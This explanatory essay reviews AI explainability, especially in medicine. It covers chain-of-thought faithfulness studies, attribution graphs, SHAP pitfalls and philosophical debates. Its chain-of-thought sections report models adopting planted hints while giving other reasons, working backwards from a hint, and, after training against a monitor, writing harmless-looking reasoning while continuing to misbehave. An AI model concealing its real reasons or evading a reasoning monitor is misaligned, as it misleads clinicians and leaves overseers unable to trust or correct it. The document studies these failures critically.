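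*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled looking up a remembered table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it gave the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation was plausible and arithmetically correct, but it left out the lookup.

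Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a chain of thought to be faithful:

- Each step is relevant, so that changing it could change the answer.
- The answer depends on the steps and not on something else.
- The text includes every critical cause of the answer.
- The reasoning is sound.

They do not ask for a record of every internal operation. The last condition seems out of place, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain that bad reasoning. They partly admit this when they point out that a model can itself reason badly.

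Errors in a model's written reasoning can show that it is incomplete. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the long side is 16, later uses the correct value of 13 without comment, and answers 30. Using 16 would give 33, so the model must have corrected the mistake in a step it didn't write down.

Many researchers nevertheless treat these texts as explanations. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chain-of-thought methods. In 217 of the papers (22%), a method or safety argument depended on the text being faithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers (40%).

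### Hints that the reasons leave out

Researchers can test completeness by planting a cause. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

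Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time. In the other cases, the written reasoning gave other grounds for the hinted answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times in response to five kinds of written hint, and disclosed it in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

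| Hint in the question | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data label gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The hints with the lowest rates are most like those found in a hospital. A patient's notes often contain a senior doctor's opinion or an earlier diagnosis. If a model adopts that opinion and then justifies it from the symptoms, a colleague could mistake the result for an independent second opinion.

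These percentages are less exact than they look. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the definition of disclosure was broader. The definition has a large effect. For the same responses to the professor hint, accepting any matching phrase gave a disclosure rate of 97.3%, while the 53.9% in the table comes from another language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

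It also matters which text people read. These models usually write a long working text and then a short final answer, and a user may see only the answer. In an approximate keyword count, the working text mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a doctor who reads only the answer misses the hint.

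Unfaithful reasoning also appears without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether drug A lasts longer than drug B and when asked whether drug B lasts longer than drug A, with different reasons each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, but their reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

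### Tests on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran the hint test on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They used three commercial models from 2025, which scored between 86% and 92% without hints. The hint simply stated that a particular option was correct. When it was wrong, the results were:

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
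|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

It can be reasonable for a model to trust a user who states the answer, but the medical justification that follows is misleading because a reader would take it to be the reason for the model's answer. Mentioning the hint did not make the models more careful. Claude mentioned it most often but still followed it four times out of five.

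Barez and colleagues describe an older experiment in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 picked up the pattern, but their explanations never mentioned it. Afolabi and colleagues, however, found that a similar pattern had almost no effect on the 2025 models.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the evidence the models cited affected their answers. Each model had to support every step of its reasoning with a phrase from the question. The researchers blanked out one phrase at a time and asked again, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. They take this as a sign that the reasons were often unfaithful, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can use a phrase and still reach the same answer without it. The alert that needs 10 of 20 warning signs, for example, counts every sign, but it still goes off if one sign is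 removed for a patient who has all 20. A patient in an exam question may likewise have several findings that each point to the right diagnosis.

The paper also states that removing phrases improved answers more often than it harmed them, but by its own figures, average accuracy fell by one to five points. The claim compares two rates with very different bases. The first is the share of removals that corrected an answer among the 8 to 14 questions a model had got wrong, and the second is the share that spoiled an answer among the 86 to 92 it had got right.

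Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details instead of removing them. Their edits reversed the severity of a condition, negated a finding or changed the patient's age or sex. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute illness and chose the same drug. Across 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant words in the reasoning.

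That figure does not mean that 72.9% of the reasoning was unfaithful. Two doctors checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. Some details may also have been irrelevant, in which case good reasoning could leave them out. A low figure is not a reliable sign of quality either. Meditron-7B had the lowest, 26%, but it answered only 24% of the original questions correctly and often changed its answer when the question changed.

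Two other results are more persuasive. When Xu and colleagues inserted errors into the reasoning or cut it short, accuracy hardly changed. The models also did just as well without being asked to reason step by step. So the models could mostly answer these exam questions without the written reasoning. But the 11 models were small and much weaker than the best ones now available.

### Whether an omission makes a reason unfaithful

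In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasons with incomplete ones. A network performs many operations at once, and any short text must omit most of them. A text that leaves out the hint may still describe other things that influenced the answer.

They support this with tests on small models. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test, replaced all of it with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, so the text had some effect on the answer. They also had the models answer the same question repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in data labels or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

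These results show that an explanation can still affect the answer when it leaves out a hint. But they are of little help to a doctor, who normally reads one explanation, not 16. The three-dots test also cannot distinguish honest reasoning from a justification prompted by the hint. A model might start from the professor's opinion, write an argument for it and then base its answer on that argument. The argument would affect the answer, but the reader would not know that it came from the professor's opinion. An explanation that leaves out what changed the answer is misleading, even if it is described as only incomplete.

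The objection is stronger for difficult problems. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a model sometimes cannot complete a task without writing down intermediate results, in which case the text is part of the computation. Even incomplete text can be useful for supervision, since a monitor only needs some sign of bad behaviour to appear in it. A model may need written steps for a long dose calculation but not for a familiar diagnosis, which suggests testing faithfulness separately for each kind of task.

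Training models to write better-looking reasons could make those reasons more misleading. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable. The models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave.

### Tracing the computation behind one answer

Attribution graphs do not rely on the model's own account. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. The researchers first train a replacement for part of the network, with up to 30 million units. As in the sparse autoencoders for medical images, only a few units are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a disease or a word the model is about to write.

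The replacement is itself only a rough surrogate for the original model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest version predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of cases, though the researchers chose fairly hard cases, in which the original was right but less than 80% confident. To study one prompt, they therefore add corrections for every error the replacement makes on it. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on at each point. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original.

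An attribution graph shows how the active units influence each other and the output. The strength of the link from unit s to unit t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is how active unit s is and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. A full graph can have millions of links, so software keeps only the most influential parts, and researchers group similar units and name them.

The corrections guarantee the matching output, so the evidence that the graph is faithful comes instead from changing units in the original model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a medical case from Anthropic's research, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to suggest what else to ask a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. The graph ran from the symptoms through units for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy,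 to a question about another of its signs. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia units, the model's leading suggestion became a question about reduced appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis of a bile-duct or gallbladder problem. This result is much better evidence than a written statement that the model had considered pre-eclampsia.

Attribution graphs can also expose false reasons. In another example that Barez and colleagues cite, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. In its written solution, the model appeared to calculate the answer. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

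### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs cannot show why the model drew on one word and not another, because their method fixes the attention patterns. In their example, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model chose B because of units marking B as the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year. This is a serious gap for medicine because many tests of medical models use multiple-choice questions.

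The graphs also normally show only active units. If a model answers because something has switched off its tendency to say "I don't know", the graph omits the inactive units that help explain the answer. People can't interpret the correction terms, which make up almost the whole graph for some unusual prompts.

Making a graph readable means removing more detail. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 units and other elements had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean it accounted for all the important influences. The score fell to 0.70 when the graph was cut to 55 elements and to 0.58 when it was cut to 27. Even the smaller versions take effort to understand, and Ameisen and colleagues call their published accounts "simplified stories".

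Tests on the original model support the graphs only in part. The influence between two units in a graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first unit in the original model. When the researchers compared larger sets of changes, the replacement model behaved much like the original at one layer after the change, but the differences grew in later layers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making the graphs, describes them as "(partially)" revealing the model's steps.

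### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph explains one output, and its parts may not mean the same thing on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues examined 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no unit that was active in all of them. Someone who saw a unit labelled "say *during*" in one graph would have been wrong to expect it in all the others.

The connections in the replacement model are the same for every prompt, so researchers could in principle get a system-level explanation by reading them directly. But many connections link units that never matter together, which makes the full set hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues managed to get such an explanation for the addition of small numbers.

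Researchers have since tried to compare graphs across prompts. Questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" make a good test because earlier studies, in which people read the graphs by hand, had found that several models retrieve the state and then its capital. *ADAG* (2026) automates this analysis for a whole set of such questions. It traces each answer, sorts the units into 64 groups by what activates them and what they affect, and uses a language model to describe each group. This covers far more cases than a single graph, but they all have the same form.

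*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* outlines tests of whether an interpretation stays stable across prompts, but its evidence so far is limited to a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, and short factual prompts. Medical cases vary much more, so a hospital would want to know whether the pre-eclampsia units still drive the answer when the headache comes first in the notes, when another doctor has already written "gallstones", or when the patient describes the pain in her own words.

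## What cannot be inferred from an explanation

An explanation can be completely faithful and still lead people to a false conclusion if they use it to answer a question it does not cover. Three such inferences are especially tempting:

| Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Frailty matters most to the model on average. | Frailty mattered to this patient's score. |
| These explanations are correct for these patients. | These explanations show how the model works. |
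| The model uses this feature. | Changing the feature will help the patient. |

In every row, the premise can be true while the conclusion is false. To be valid, each inference needs an extra premise that the explanation does not include.

### From the whole system to one patient

In the four-patient model, frailty has a permutation importance of 0.04 and the drug's is 0.02, so frailty matters more overall. But frailty makes no difference to the predictions for patients off the drug, who are half the population. A doctor who explained those patients' scores by their frailty would be wrong, even though the ranking is correct.

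The inference from a feature's overall importance to its importance for one patient would be valid if frailty changed every patient's prediction by the same amount. An additive model doesn't guarantee this for a feature with many values. For example, it might raise the risk steeply with age after 70 and not at all before, so age could rank first overall even though a 40-year-old would get the same score at 50. The inference therefore requires a premise about the feature's effect at this patient's values, and the easiest way to check that premise is to change the feature and run the model again.

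Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves open. They showed 200 British adults explanations of a logistic regression or a small decision tree that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Both models were readable, so the researchers could be sure the explanations were faithful. Each participant judged eight statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The right answer to four of them was "impossible to infer", but participants chose it fewer than twice on average.

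One of those four statements, shown with a chart that ranked features by overall importance, said that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The chart did not show the direction of any effect, so nobody could tell from it whether the statement was true. People who answered wrongly were more confident than those who answered correctly. This shows that people read too much into a global ranking, though the question was about the direction of an effect, not whether a feature mattered for one patient. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning, so the results may not apply to developers.

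People can make a similar mistake about accuracy. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes software that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. It detected a larger share of arrests than the dispatchers, who recognise about 75%. But less than 1% of calls involve an arrest, and the software produced many false alarms.

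Suppose, for example, that 100 of 10,000 calls are about cardiac arrests. The software detects 85 of them and gives a false alarm for 3% of the other 9,900 calls, which is 297 alarms. It classifies about 97% of all calls correctly, but only 22% of its alerts are correct (85 out of 382). A dispatcher who judges an alert by the 97% figure is using the wrong number. The real software gave no reasons or confidence level with its alerts, so dispatchers could not easily judge whether a particular alert was right.

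Even a prediction that matches the average for a group can be wrong for everyone in it. A risk model is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. The four-patient model predicts 40% for everyone off the drug. If the real rates were 20% for patients who are not frail and 60% for those who are, the model would be well calibrated for this group, but every prediction would be off by 20 points. To rely on a measure of accuracy for one patient, a doctor needs to know that it holds for patients who are similar in the ways that matter. Here, that would require checking the model's accuracy separately for frail patients.

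### From individual explanations to the whole system

A doctor who uses a model every day may read hundreds of instance-level explanations and feel familiar with it. Even if every explanation is correct, the doctor could still miss something important. If a coding error affects one patient in 500, a random sample of 100 explanations has an 82% chance of including no affected patient.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understood a model after reading such explanations. The model, a random forest of 100 trees, used seven features to predict whether a borrower would default on a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with colours showing the SHAP value of each feature. They could load more requests or invent their own to see what the model predicted. Forty people took part under a researcher's supervision, and 107 took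 part online without supervision.

Participants explored the table for up to ten minutes, then rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they also understood the effects of individual values and possible interactions. They then wrote an explanation of how the model worked and answered eight questions about its predictions. Finally, they saw their results and rated their understanding again.

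| | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating after exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Average rating after seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Share who lowered their rating | 63% | 72% |
| Average number of correct answers out of 8 | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Participants had learned something, since guessing would have given 1.86 correct answers, but they had learned less than they thought. Psychologists call this overestimate an illusion of explanatory depth. People also tend to overrate their understanding of bicycles until they have to explain how one works.

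Six participants thought aloud during the task. All of them realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. Some assumed that increasing a feature's value would always push the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not.

The study does not show that the SHAP values caused the illusion. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only the predictions and at 4.75 after also seeing the explanations. Nobody took the test without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. People might also lower their ratings after a poor result on any hard test. The participants were lay people looking at loans, so doctors might do better with a medical model. Still, the low scores are striking because participants could see many explanations and try out cases of their own. Preliminary results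 in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) also suggest that people overestimate how far Shapley explanations generalise.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) also give a mathematical reason for caution in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, where they ask what a user can rule out after reading an explanation. Of all the models of a certain type that would give this patient the same score, the explanation leaves only those that would also produce the same explanation. If the remaining models could still make every combination of predictions for other patients that was possible without it, the explanation is uninformative about those patients.

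They prove that SHAP values are uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, if the features vary continuously. A patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for records that share at least one exact value with the patient. A deep enough tree can put each of the remaining patients in a tiny region of their own and give them any prediction, without changing the outputs that the SHAP values depend on. The same is true for any finite number of explanations. But SHAP values become informative if the user knows that the tree has a limited depth.

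This standard is very strict, because only what a user can rule out with certainty counts. By the same standard, a user who saw a model's predictions for a thousand patients would learn nothing about its prediction for the next one. In practice, a random sample of explanations can support conclusions about what is typical of the model, provided the sample represents the patients the conclusion is about. A guarantee that covers every patient requires the user to know something about the model itself, such as how complex it is.

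### What combined SHAP values show and hide

Even a complete set of correct explanations is easy to misread. These are the SHAP values for everyone in the four-patient model:

| Patient | Prediction | Frailty | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not frail, not on the drug | 0.40 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Frail, not on the drug | 0.40 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Not frail, on the drug | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Frail, on the drug | 0.60 | +0.15 | +0.05 |

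For patients off the drug, frailty does not change the predicted risk. The value for frailty rises from −0.05 for patients who are not frail to +0.05 for those who are, but the drug's value falls from +0.05 to −0.05 and cancels the increase. Someone who looked only at the frailty values would wrongly conclude that frailty adds ten points to these patients' predicted risk.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a model that predicts heart disease. In one group of similar patients, older patients had higher SHAP values for age. But increasing one patient's age and changing nothing else lowered the predicted risk. A feature's SHAP values reliably show how the prediction changes with that feature only if the model is additive, at least among similar patients.

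Günther and colleagues propose adding a card to each explanation so that doctors can check this. The card for age would plot the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and show the largest and smallest changes in prediction that changing age produces in that group. If those two changes are far apart, the doctor should not use the SHAP values to predict the effect of age.

They also designed a card for counterfactual explanations and tried it on a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree's explanation for one rejected applicant was that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would have led to a loan. The card adds that this is guaranteed only if the applicant does not open a checking account. An applicant who saw the explanation without the card could save the money, open an account and be surprised by a second rejection.

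Analysts often turn SHAP values into a system-level explanation by averaging their sizes across N patients:

importance of feature j = (1/N) × Σ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

In the four-patient model, this gives 0.10 for frailty and 0.05 for the drug. The ranking is reasonable, but it hides the interaction. Imagine another model in which frailty adds 20 points to everyone's risk and the drug adds ten:

| | Not on the drug | On the drug |
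|---|---|---|
| Not frail | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Frail | 0.45 | 0.55 |

This model's averages are also 0.10 and 0.05, so the two bar charts would be identical. Yet the drug raises everyone's predicted risk in this model, while in the four-patient model it lowers it for half the patients.

Averages also make rare effects look small. In an additive model, a feature that adds 30 percentage points to the risk of one patient in 100 has an average of about 0.006. It ranks below a feature that adds only two points but is present in half the patients, which has an average of 0.010. A doctor treating a patient with the rare feature would need to know about the 30 points.

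An average SHAP value of zero does not even prove that a model ignores a feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every case in the data. This can happen because interventional SHAP values also depend on combinations of features that never occur, where the model's outputs can mask the feature's real effect. They prove that a small average does mean the feature has little effect if the SHAP values are calculated on records made by shuffling each column of the data separately. Shuffling can create impossible patients like those that distort partial dependence plots, but here they help reveal effects that the ordinary average can miss.

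Combining explanations is most helpful when the analyst keeps the individual values. If we plot a dot for each patient in the four-patient model, the patients on the drug split into two groups, with drug values of +0.05 and −0.05. In the additive model with the same averages, they would all be at +0.05. As with ICE curves, colouring the dots by frailty would show that the drug's effect depends on frailty.

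Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used this approach on three medical datasets in *Explainable AI for Trees*. In records of 14,407 Americans, they found rare factors that greatly increased the predicted risk of death, and groups of people who had high or low risk for similar reasons. They also found interactions between risk factors for worsening kidney disease. For a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, they explained its errors instead of its predictions, which helped them identify the features making it less accurate over time.

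SHAP interaction values separate a feature's own contribution from its contribution in combination with other features. For the patient who is frail and on the drug, these would be 0.10 for frailty, zero for the drug and 0.10 for the combination. That is a better account than the ordinary SHAP values of +0.15 for frailty and +0.05 for the drug, but a model with 79 features has 3,081 pairs, far too many to show a doctor.

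### From the model to the disease

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes a test of explanation methods in which clinicians saw statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". This could mean that the model would give a lower score if someone entered a lower cholesterol value, or that lowering the patient's cholesterol would make them less likely to become ill. An explanation of a model supports only the first claim, but most readers would probably take the statement to mean the second.

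Carriero and colleagues used a simulation to show how much an explanation of a model's predictions can differ from the real causes. They invented a set of causal relationships involving kidney disease and generated data from it, so they knew what caused what. They trained a boosted-tree model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to predict who had kidney disease from four features: smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin use.

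The model worked well. On 100,000 new patients, its area under the curve, the measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.80. It was also well calibrated. But the SHAP values would have been a terrible guide to treatment:

| Feature | Real effect in the simulation | What the SHAP values suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Raises the risk by raising blood pressure | Least important feature |
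| Age | Raises the risk | Older patients have a lower risk |
| Insulin | None | Strongest sign of a higher risk |

Smoking looks unimportant because high blood pressure is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. In the simulation, smoking harms the kidneys only by raising blood pressure. Once the model has blood pressure as an input, smoking adds little to the prediction. A smoker might conclude that it is fine to continue, although stopping would help prevent the high blood pressure that leads to the disease.

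Age looks protective because all the patients are in hospital. Both old age and kidney disease make people more likely to be admitted, so admission is a collider, a common effect of two things. Selecting people by a collider can create a false association between its causes, or reverse a real one. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in each age group:

| | Under 65 | 65 or older |
|---|---|---|
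| People with kidney disease | 100 | 200 |
| Admitted, with kidney disease | 50 | 120 |
| Admitted, without kidney disease | 45 | 320 |
| Share of admitted patients with kidney disease | 53% | 27% |

Kidney disease is twice as common in the older group as in the younger one, but among hospital patients it is about half as common in the older group, because older people go into hospital for many other reasons. The model's lower score for older patients is therefore correct in this hospital. Carriero and colleagues point out that developers might reasonably keep such a pattern if they intend to use the model in similar hospitals. A doctor who rejected the model because the effect of age looked wrong could be rejecting a good predictor.

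A collider can also be one of the model's own inputs. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the example of predicting diabetes from blood glucose and recent carbohydrate intake. Blood glucose is the collider because both diabetes and eating carbohydrates can raise it. If a patient with high glucose has just eaten a lot of carbohydrates, the meal may explain the reading, so diabetes is less likely. High carbohydrate intake can therefore lower the predicted risk, but this does not mean that eating more carbohydrates helps prevent diabetes.

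Insulin looks harmful in the simulation because of a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together. The confounder is diabetes, which causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. The data don't record diabetes, so the model uses insulin as a substitute. If patients stopped taking insulin, the model would give them a lower score, but their kidneys would be no safer and their diabetes would probably get worse. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) similarly warns that a high SHAP value may come from a feature that stands in for an unmeasured cause.

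More faithful explanations would not solve this problem, because the SHAP values describe patterns that do help the model predict kidney disease. A model interpretable by design would not solve it either. Anyone can read the weight of lactate in the sepsis formula, but removing lactate from the blood would lower the score without treating the infection. Readers tend to treat every coefficient in a regression model as the effect of changing that feature, although the necessary assumptions usually hold for one feature at most. Epidemiologists call this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, after the table in which medical papers often list the coefficients.

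Inferring from an explanation that changing a feature would change the outcome assumes that the feature affects the outcome and that the model's estimate matches the size of the effect. A randomised trial of changing the feature is the best evidence for this. Without one, researchers have to account for anything that influences both the feature and the outcome, and for how patients entered the data. Some newer explanation methods try to do this, but they need a diagram of how all the relevant variables affect one another, which is rarely available for a medical model with many features.

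Developers can design a model to predict what would happen under one treatment. If their causal assumptions are right, a doctor can use it to compare a patient's risk with and without that treatment. The model may also include age, blood pressure and insulin, but its estimates for these features do not show how changing them would affect the patient's risk.

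## Whether a simplified explanation can still give understanding

Some critics object to post hoc explanations even when nobody draws a careless conclusion from them. They argue that an explanation simpler than the black box must misdescribe it, so its readers only feel that they understand the system. Defenders reply that scientists learn a great deal from simplified models that nobody believes are literally true.

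### The argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin states the objection bluntly: "Explanations must be wrong." The argument has four steps:

1. A post hoc explanation is a separate model that imitates most of what the black box does.
2. If it imitated the black box perfectly, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the black box.
3. So if people do need the black box, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs.
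4. Users who can't tell which inputs those are can't trust the explanation for any of them, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion about medicine in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They agree that the approximation cannot be perfect, and add that the reasons it gives are not necessarily the real reasons for a prediction. Doctors may therefore come away with a false impression that they understand the black box better, which Babic, Gerke and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

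Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates the objection in a more modest form that is harder to refute. In this form, the objection is that explanation models probably give no significant understanding, because they do not compute the same function as the black box and they match its outputs imperfectly. Fleisher accepts that the models have both defects but denies that the conclusion follows.

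Some post hoc explanations don't have these defects. "Off the drug, this patient's score would have been 40%" comes from running the four-patient model again. It is true, though it covers much less than the whole model, and it can't be wrong about other patients because it is only about this one. A surrogate can also be perfect within a limited group. On a ward where everyone is frail, "40%, plus 20 points for the drug" reproduces every score, but the hospital would still need the full model for everyone else. Rudin's argument holds only for surrogates meant to cover every input.

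Rudin would prefer to call many of these statements "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Those names are more modest, but readers couldn't tell from them what a particular summary leaves out.

The fourth step also has a gap. The hospital has both models' outputs for each patient and can compare them. The fall-prevention surrogate disagrees with its black box about 50 patients in 1,000, so the software could withhold the explanation for those 50. The other 950 would still get a false reason, because the surrogate mentions medicines and the black box uses only age. Most of the harm in this example therefore comes from cases where the outputs match. Rudin separately warns that surrogates can give false reasons in such cases, but does not prove that all of them do.

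A bad explanation also does not make the black box less accurate. It only fails to provide the extra assurance people wanted from an explanation, such as assurance that the model does not rely on shortcuts.

Having the model itself may not be enough either. *No silver bullet* (2023) points out that interpretable models have no rigorous definition, and argues that they still need explaining. For example, in the small decision tree built from the four-patient model, the path for a frail patient off the drug includes frailty even though frailty did not affect the result.

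### Incomplete, inaccurate or misleading

Someone who calls an explanation "wrong" may mean that it is incomplete (it leaves something out), inaccurate (it gives a false output for at least one patient), or misleading (it leads people to a wrong answer to the question they are asking).

Any explanation short of the full model is incomplete, but the other two faults can occur separately. Suppose a doctor wants to know how the drug affects the score of a patient who is frail and on it. The correct answer is that it raises the score by 20 points. All four of these explanations are incomplete:

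| Explanation | Wrong about any patient's score? | Would the doctor get the drug's effect right? |
|---|---|---|
| Off the drug, this patient's score would have been 40% | No | Yes |
| Very narrow LIME fit: 0.40 × frailty + 0.20 × drug | Yes, for patients with neither feature | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot: the average is 40% with or without the drug | No | No |
| Best additive surrogate: 0.30 + 0.20 × frailty | Yes, for every patient | No |

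Rudin's four steps show at most that a surrogate must be inaccurate somewhere. The narrow LIME fit is inaccurate for a quarter of patients, giving them a risk of zero instead of 40%, but it gives the correct answer to this doctor's question. The numbers in the partial dependence plot are all correct, but the plot would still mislead the doctor.

Babic and colleagues say that explanations mislead people, but they don't establish how often. Reasons that are "not necessarily" the real ones may still be real in many cases, and the article contains no measurements. The loan experiment by Chromik and colleagues gives Babic and colleagues' claim some support, since most participants overrated their understanding, but it had no comparison group without explanations.

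Babic and colleagues also make an exception for researchers, who may use many different approximations to come up with hypotheses. That seems right, because a researcher would test a hypothesis before relying on it. But a doctor can sometimes test one too, by changing one input and running the model again. Babic and colleagues themselves recommend letting users request outputs for altered inputs, which is the way to produce a counterfactual explanation, one of the methods they list as post hoc.

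### Falsehoods that help people understand

Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true. Without this requirement, the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston would still count as an explanation of fire. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanations of black boxes usually cannot meet this requirement, and that researchers should therefore aim for understanding, which can rest partly on falsehoods. Some philosophers say that only the central claims must be true. Catherine Elgin goes further and calls the simplifications in scientific models "felicitous falsehoods".

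One of Páez's premises was that nobody could trace a neural network's successes and failures to particular paths through its hidden layers. Attribution graphs now partly do this for some prompts. But the graphs are heavily simplified, so the question of what people can learn from a simplification remains.

The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. It relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T, with R as a constant. It treats the molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other, which is false. The van der Waals equation corrects for both, using numbers a and b that differ between gases:

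(P + a × n² / V²) × (V − n × b) = n × R × T

For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 24.6-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give nearly the same pressure, about one atmosphere. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 39. The forces between molecules barely matter at low pressure, and leaving them out makes it easier to see the factors that do matter.

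Fleisher argues that LIME can help people in the same way. Its linear models are simple enough to follow. They give zero weight to features that make no important difference, and they leave out some real influences so that users can focus on the ones that interest them. Biologists also leave out real influences. One model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours falsely assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution, but ignoring them makes the long-term benefit of sharing easier to see.

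Holm similarly argues that if the ideal gas law can provide genuine explanations of a complex phenomenon, then methods for explaining AI can too. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) quote this comparison in their review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*.

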